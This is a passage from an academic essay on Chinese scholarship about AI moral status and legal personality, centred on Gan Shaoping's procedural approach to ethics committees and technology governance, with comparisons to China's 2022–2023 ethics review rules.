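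The weakest step in Luo and Li Tao's argument is the account of responsibility. They complain that responsibility becomes diffuse when a self-driving car crashes, since the driver, the carmaker and the technology supplier are all involved. Their solution is to treat responsibility as distributed across a network of designers, users, technical systems and social surroundings, which seems to restate the problem. They assign tasks to designers and users, but someone must still decide how much each of them has to pay after an accident, and the technical system cannot pay.

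Both the Marxist argument and Luo and Li Tao's paper are concerned with words that let powerful people escape blame. In the Marxist argument, the worry is that a company could blame the machine if AI is called a "subject". Luo and Li Tao worry about calling it a "tool". They point out that Tesla, after accidents, has stressed that its Autopilot system only assists the driver, although the name encourages drivers to rely on it. Both worries are reasonable, since a company can use whichever word suits its case.

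### Legal personality without moral status

Chinese lawyers have been arguing about whether AI should have legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. The law can grant this to something that has no moral status. A company can own a building and lose a lawsuit, but shareholders who close it down do not wrong the company. The law treats it as a person for people's convenience, so that creditors know which assets back its debts and investors usually risk only what they put in. Moral status can also exist without legal personality, as it did for enslaved people when the law treated them as property.

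Feng Jie uses the examples of enslaved people and companies to argue against legal personality for robots. A legal person must be able to understand and act on rights and duties, and the law must have a good policy reason to recognise it. Enslaved people had this capacity, but lawmakers refused to recognise them as legal persons. Companies have it through the people who act for them. Feng thinks robots have neither the capacity nor a policy reason in their favour. If a robot injures someone, the owner, maker or user can pay or set up a compensation fund, or the law can require insurance. People pay in every case, so making the robot a legal person adds nothing.

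In *人工智能民事主体资格论* (2019), Shi Guanbin sees no obstacle in principle to granting AI civil personality. Shi would treat compulsory insurance money as the robot's own assets, like a company's registered capital. This is close to Feng's compensation fund, except that the robot would own the money. Shi thinks the question of personality is not urgent and depends on what best serves human interests. Feng applies much the same test, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Yin Qiushi's paper on AI in civil law, *民事法律关系理论视角下的人工智能* (2024), also holds that AI could have rights, but finds that the benefits would be small and the costs high.

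Other lawyers pay more attention to the AI's own characteristics. Sun Zhanli (2018), in *智能机器人法律人格问题论析*, on robots' legal personality, requires autonomous awareness and the ability to express a will. Ling Chen (2024), in *有限理性存在者* ("Bounded Rational Existence"), would let the law set different levels of standing for robots. Feng rejects levels. In Feng's view, something either is a legal person or isn't, though some legal persons can have more rights than others. Sun Na (2024), in *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考*, a reconsideration of AI's legal status, would treat AI like a person of limited capacity who has a guardian.

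Mrs Lin's robot would gain little from any of this. Legal personality might let her claim against the robot's insurance if it dropped her, but the law could still allow her to shut it down, as it allows shareholders to dissolve a company. A guardian could object on the robot's behalf, but Mrs Lin would be the obvious person to fill that role.

### Gan's place in the debate

Gan never discussed this case, but his general theory implies that Mrs Lin owes the robot nothing. Leaving it on would be a kindness that nobody could demand of her, like kindness to animals. He therefore agrees with Li Jianhua and the Marxist argument, but for a different reason. A machine that came to understand moral principles would be a problem for Gan's theory, but a Marxist could still say that it had not become a moral subject through labour.

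Yang presents concern for robots as the next step in moral progress after concern for animals. This argument would not persuade Gan, who had already rejected animal rights and thinks extending them was a mistake. Yang would first have to defend the claims of animals, or else show that robots could be moral agents in Gan's demanding sense.

The only direct reply to Gan's essay found so far is one paragraph in a nine-page article by Yang, who names Gan only in the references. Luo and Li Tao do not cite Gan. Hou's survey also omits him, though it mainly covers work from July 2017 onwards and Gan's essay appeared slightly earlier.

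Dai's paper on the quasi-other appeared in *Studies in Ethics*, the journal that had published Gan's essay. It separates being a moral agent from being a moral patient, which Gan's argument links, but these facts do not show that Dai was answering Gan. Li Jianhua's conclusion is the closest to Gan's, but it is common among humanists, and there is no sign that Li took it from him.

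## Gan Shaoping on governing AI and other new technologies

If robots cannot be responsible for what they do, people have to decide which robots to build and how to use them. Gan's proposals for making such decisions come mostly from his writings on genetics, medicine and basic science, so applying them to AI requires some inference. He published the main proposals between 2002 and 2006, more than a decade before the robot essay. He wants the people concerned to debate the issue under fair rules, early enough to affect what happens.

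### Ethics at the start of research

In 2005 Gan commented on a report about China's long-term strategy for basic science. He liked the report but thought it neglected ethics, and he asked for a new section on how ethics should guide research. Gan thinks the common assumption that basic science needs little ethical guidance is out of date. People who assume this reason that finding out how nature works harms nobody, and that moral questions arise only when someone applies the discovery.

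Gan says that a theory can be neutral about values, but an experiment is an action, and we can judge it like any other. A drug trial puts its subjects' health at risk even if the researchers only want knowledge. An experiment may also create risks outside the laboratory. Gan's example is genetically modified organisms, since nobody could yet say how they would interact with their surroundings.

He adds that theory and application have grown together in the most active fields, so researchers often have a use in mind from the start and are responsible from then on. To take a case Gan does not discuss, a team that plans to train a system to read emotions from faces can foresee that employers might use it on their staff, and can consider this before collecting any photographs.

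Gan therefore wants research teams to assess a project's goal, means and unwanted side effects before they start, and to go ahead only if the overall assessment is positive. If a project's scientific value conflicts with its social value, he thinks the social value should take priority. He calls this responsibility collective because teams do the research, and he wants open discussion in which a senior scientist's opinion is not decisive. In 2025 Gan wrote that organised groups can be moral agents because they have a structure and procedures for making decisions. This makes Yang Tongjin's comparison between robots and companies harder for him to dismiss, though he could still use Feng Jie's answer to it.

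Gan holds scientists responsible even for consequences that are still hard to foresee. This demand is too strong as it stands, because nobody can weigh a consequence that nobody has thought of. It makes more sense as a duty for scientists to keep looking for bad effects and to change course when they find them, and an assessment at the start would not be enough to meet that duty.

Gan expects discussion among scientists to produce written norms, like the British Computer Society's code of conduct from the mid-1980s. When neither the law nor these norms can settle a case, he would send it to an ethics committee of scientists, lawyers, ethicists, politicians and representatives of social organisations. Such committees would also assess major national strategies and advise the politicians who decide on them. He asked China to set up an independent national committee.

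### Why people who disagree need a procedure

In his 2002 essay on the functions of applied ethics in democratic times, Gan argues against letting ethicists write the rules. Traditional ethics, he says, gave individuals practical wisdom worth keeping, such as the Golden Rule. But some thinkers also drew up moral plans for the whole of society, and Gan traces this ambition from Plato's ideal state to the Nazis, who murdered millions in the name of a perfect world.

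The comparison is harsh on Plato, but Gan's objections do not depend on it. Gan argues that people who impose a moral plan take away everyone else's choice, even if the plan is good, and that people who aim at a perfect society tend to sacrifice actual individuals to it.

Gan argues that when citizens hold many different values, no single moral theory can prevail without force, but people can still agree on a procedure for settling disputes that is open to all their views. He says that, in a sense, the quality of the procedure matters more than the result. He writes that applied ethics may never produce another immortal philosopher, only one ethics committee after another, and that it will resemble a steady television serial more than a heroic epic.

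Gan admits that the procedure only looks neutral. It favors neither Buddhists nor atheists, but seeking everyone's agreement would be pointless unless everyone's will deserved respect. So the procedure assumes autonomy, which Gan connects with equal rights, tolerance and the protection of minorities. *Procedural Ethics in Applied Ethics*, a 2024 article from the CASS Institute of Philosophy, similarly bases the procedure on freedom and puts justice before goodness, meaning that fair rules take priority over any particular view of the good life.

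According to Gan, these values follow from keeping the procedure going, so no authority lays them down in advance. This argument will persuade only people who want the procedure to continue. Someone who thinks a sacred text has settled what we may do with embryos has a reason to reject a process that treats the text as one opinion among many. Gan can point out that the believer would then have to force the answer on other people. The believer may reply that saving embryos matters more than avoiding force, and using the procedure to settle that disagreement would assume that Gan is right.

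### Who sits on an ethics committee

Gan's answers about who should take part are not fully consistent. In his 2004 essay on applied ethics and civil society, he wants norms to come from the bottom up. Environmental, disability, consumer, women's and anti-abortion groups can all send representatives to an ethics committee. Ethicists contribute their knowledge, but only as participants, and the citizens concerned and their representatives make the final decision.

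In his 2002 chapter on ethics committees, Gan trusts the public much less. He says that millions of people cannot hold a conversation with one another, and that many know too little about the questions. He cites an American survey of 130 students in which 44 per cent thought an early human embryo has a brain and 21 per cent thought it can feel, although it is a small group of cells with no central nervous system. Gan wants a small committee whose members know the relevant science and moral theory, and he compares it to a panel of judges, who do not decide cases by opinion poll. The well-known committees he describes had about seven to sixteen members, drawn from law, medicine, churches and social groups.

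Both ideas could work together if organisations sent well-informed people, but Gan's chapter does not explain who would choose the organisations. The choice would matter a great deal with AI, because many of the people who know most about a system work for the company that sells it. Whoever chooses could leave out the people most likely to object, and the committee could still follow every rule of good discussion.

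Gan's committee starts from shared principles such as non-harm. Its members then try to argue their way to a compromise, and vote only if they fail. Gan borrows a scale on which support from three quarters of the members counts as a strong consensus and support from two thirds as a moderate one. He rejects the suggestion, which he attributes to Peter Singer and others, that philosophers on a committee should only check its logic, because a clear and consistent decision can still be immoral.

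His best example is an American panel from 1988, which considered whether the government should fund research on tissue from aborted fetuses, partly in the hope of treating Parkinson's disease. The panel approved the funding on condition that the decision to have an abortion stayed separate from the decision to donate. Nobody could pay the woman, and nobody could tell her about donation until she had decided on the abortion. She also could not know who would benefit, so that she would not end a pregnancy to help a relative. The members who supported this separation included some who opposed abortion altogether and others who accepted it but did not want a trade in fetal tissue.

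So the members agreed on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it, which is probably the most a committee on AI could hope for. Such a committee might decide, for example, that companies should not sell care robots that plead to stay switched on. Some members might worry about lonely customers, and others about making machines that can suffer.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

Gan's 2006 essay on proof addresses the problem that well-informed people can discuss a question fairly and still agree on something terrible. He puts basic rights beyond discussion, so no majority could make it right to enslave a minority. He accepts a vote only for dilemmas that rights leave unsettled. Even after a vote, anyone affected can appeal to a body such as a constitutional court or protest in public, and the committee must treat its solution as provisional. In the civil society essay, Gan quotes the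 German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who said that the majority's opinion is not the voice of God and that the best opinion is often found among the few.

This is a sensible reply, but it means that the procedure cannot always matter more than the result. Gan can call an agreement wrong only because he has a standard that does not come from the agreement. The standard also helps least in the hardest cases. As he says, both sides in the disputes over abortion and therapeutic cloning claim to respect human rights. They disagree about whether an embryo has the same moral standing as an adult, and a vote has to settle the policy.

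A mistake is easier to correct if its victims can complain. In the chapter on committees, Gan notes that all the members are autonomous adults, and that when interests clash irreconcilably, public morality leads them to put living people before future people, human beings before animals, and their own community before outsiders. He treats this as part of how a consensus forms, but it looks more like a source of error. If a committee had to decide whether a machine had moral status, every member would belong to the group that benefits from denying it. People could speak up for the machine, as animal protection groups do for animals, but they would have to persuade the same kind of committee that had made the mistake.

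### Changes that nobody can undo

An appeal is also of little use once the damage is permanent. In 2006 Gan wanted a ban on human cloning because he thought it would irreversibly damage people's interests. He returned to the problem in *自然性与自主性* ("Naturalness and Autonomy", 2025), an article about life extension and genetic enhancement. He rejects the view that nature sets a moral limit to what people may change. In his view, adults may alter their own bodies if they do not harm others or destroy their own ability to choose. He compares this distinction to the one between selling your labour and selling yourself into slavery.

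Parents have far less freedom to alter a child's genes for reasons other than treatment. Gan argues that only the child's later approval could justify the change, and the parents cannot know whether they will get it. The grown child cannot rebel against altered genes as they could against their upbringing. Gan does not reject every such change in principle, but it is hard to see how parents could meet his test in advance.

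Gan especially opposes parents using genetics to make a child morally better. He says that someone who can only do good has lost the freedom that morality requires. Gan does not apply this argument to machines, but it implies that if engineers built an AI that could not act badly, that inability would count against its being a moral agent. The same does not follow for an AI that can act badly but never does. In the same article, Gan quotes Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson, who point out that people who always try to do what they think is right are no less free than people who sometimes fail.

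In the article, Gan also reverses his 2008 view of dignity. He now calls autonomy the substance of human dignity and says that only human beings have dignity, because they can make rational decisions. This gives him the reason he previously lacked for denying dignity to robots. But it again raises the problem of infants, who cannot yet make rational decisions, and it would not exclude a machine that really could.

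Gan requires strict review and a social consensus for large changes to nature or the human species. If things go wrong, people must be able to control, reverse, correct and bear the harm. He wrote these conditions with genetics in mind, but they would also help distinguish AI models that a company can withdraw because they run on its own computers from those it cannot recall because thousands of people have downloaded them.

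Gan comes closer to digital technology in *隐私的层级结构与伦理向度* (2022), where he distinguishes degrees of privacy and argues that the state should give its strongest protection to the innermost, "absolute" part. He also supports a new basic right to information systems that are trustworthy and intact. Such a right would set a demanding standard for an AI assistant that reads its user's messages. He is less convincing when he treats citizens' trust in the state's handling of data as another sign that privacy is safe, since people may trust a government because they don't know what it does with their data.

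### Gan's proposals and China's rules

In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council issued *Opinions on Strengthening the Ethical Governance of Science and Technology*. The Ministry of Science and Technology and other departments followed in 2023 with trial *Measures* for ethics review. Xinmin Weekly reports that the *Measures* require researchers to promote innovation while guarding against risk. Their five principles are human welfare, respect for the right to life, fairness, reasonable control of risk, and openness and transparency.

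China now has a national science and technology ethics committee. Gan asked for one in 2005, following the example of countries such as Germany and France, but there is no evidence that his request had any influence. He also wanted the committee to be independent, which is harder to achieve than setting one up.

Cao Xiuying, Wang Xing and Lü Dong's *科技伦理治理的基本构成与实践思考* (2023), on the elements and practice of ethical governance, explains how ethics review should work under the *Opinions*. They count AI among the technologies that raise new ethical problems. In their account, review covers the protection of human subjects, the welfare of animals and harm to the environment, and committees compare the risks of research on people with its benefits. The chair can ask one or two members to review low-risk work, while the full committee considers high-risk work. The funder, the institution providing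 the facilities and the researchers' employer each check part of the project, and review continues until the project ends.

Gan would agree about the timing, and about weighing risks before research goes ahead. But he designed his committee for dilemmas that existing rules cannot settle, whereas the committees that Cao and colleagues describe mostly apply existing standards to particular projects. A single reviewer can check whether patients gave proper consent, but it takes several people with different values to debate whether anyone should build a machine that reads emotions.

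Cao and colleagues complain that most earlier Chinese ethics rules contained no penalties, and they think this encouraged violations such as the gene-edited babies affair. Gan's 2005 comment missed this problem. Gan relied on scientists to bind themselves through discussion, which does little to stop a researcher who hides the work. Gan also described respect for universal norms as a condition of international cooperation in fields such as the life sciences, whereas Cao and colleagues warn against importing Western rules on embryos and animals as if they were universal. Gan does not dispute their view that China should not treat animals as legal subjects.

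Shanghai published guidelines for humanoid robots in 2024, and organisations can choose whether to sign them. According to Xinmin Weekly, the guidelines are meant to keep the design and use of these robots in line with human morality and to protect users. Gan could accept these aims without granting the robots any moral status.

The biggest difference is in the public's role. The *Opinions* encourage the public to take a reasonable part, but Cao and colleagues give tasks only to scientists, funders, universities and the government, not to citizens' groups. Gan wants these groups to have seats on the committee, and he wants people to be able to challenge committee decisions they think are mistaken. He suggested, as an example, that they could take their complaints to a constitutional court, which China does not have.
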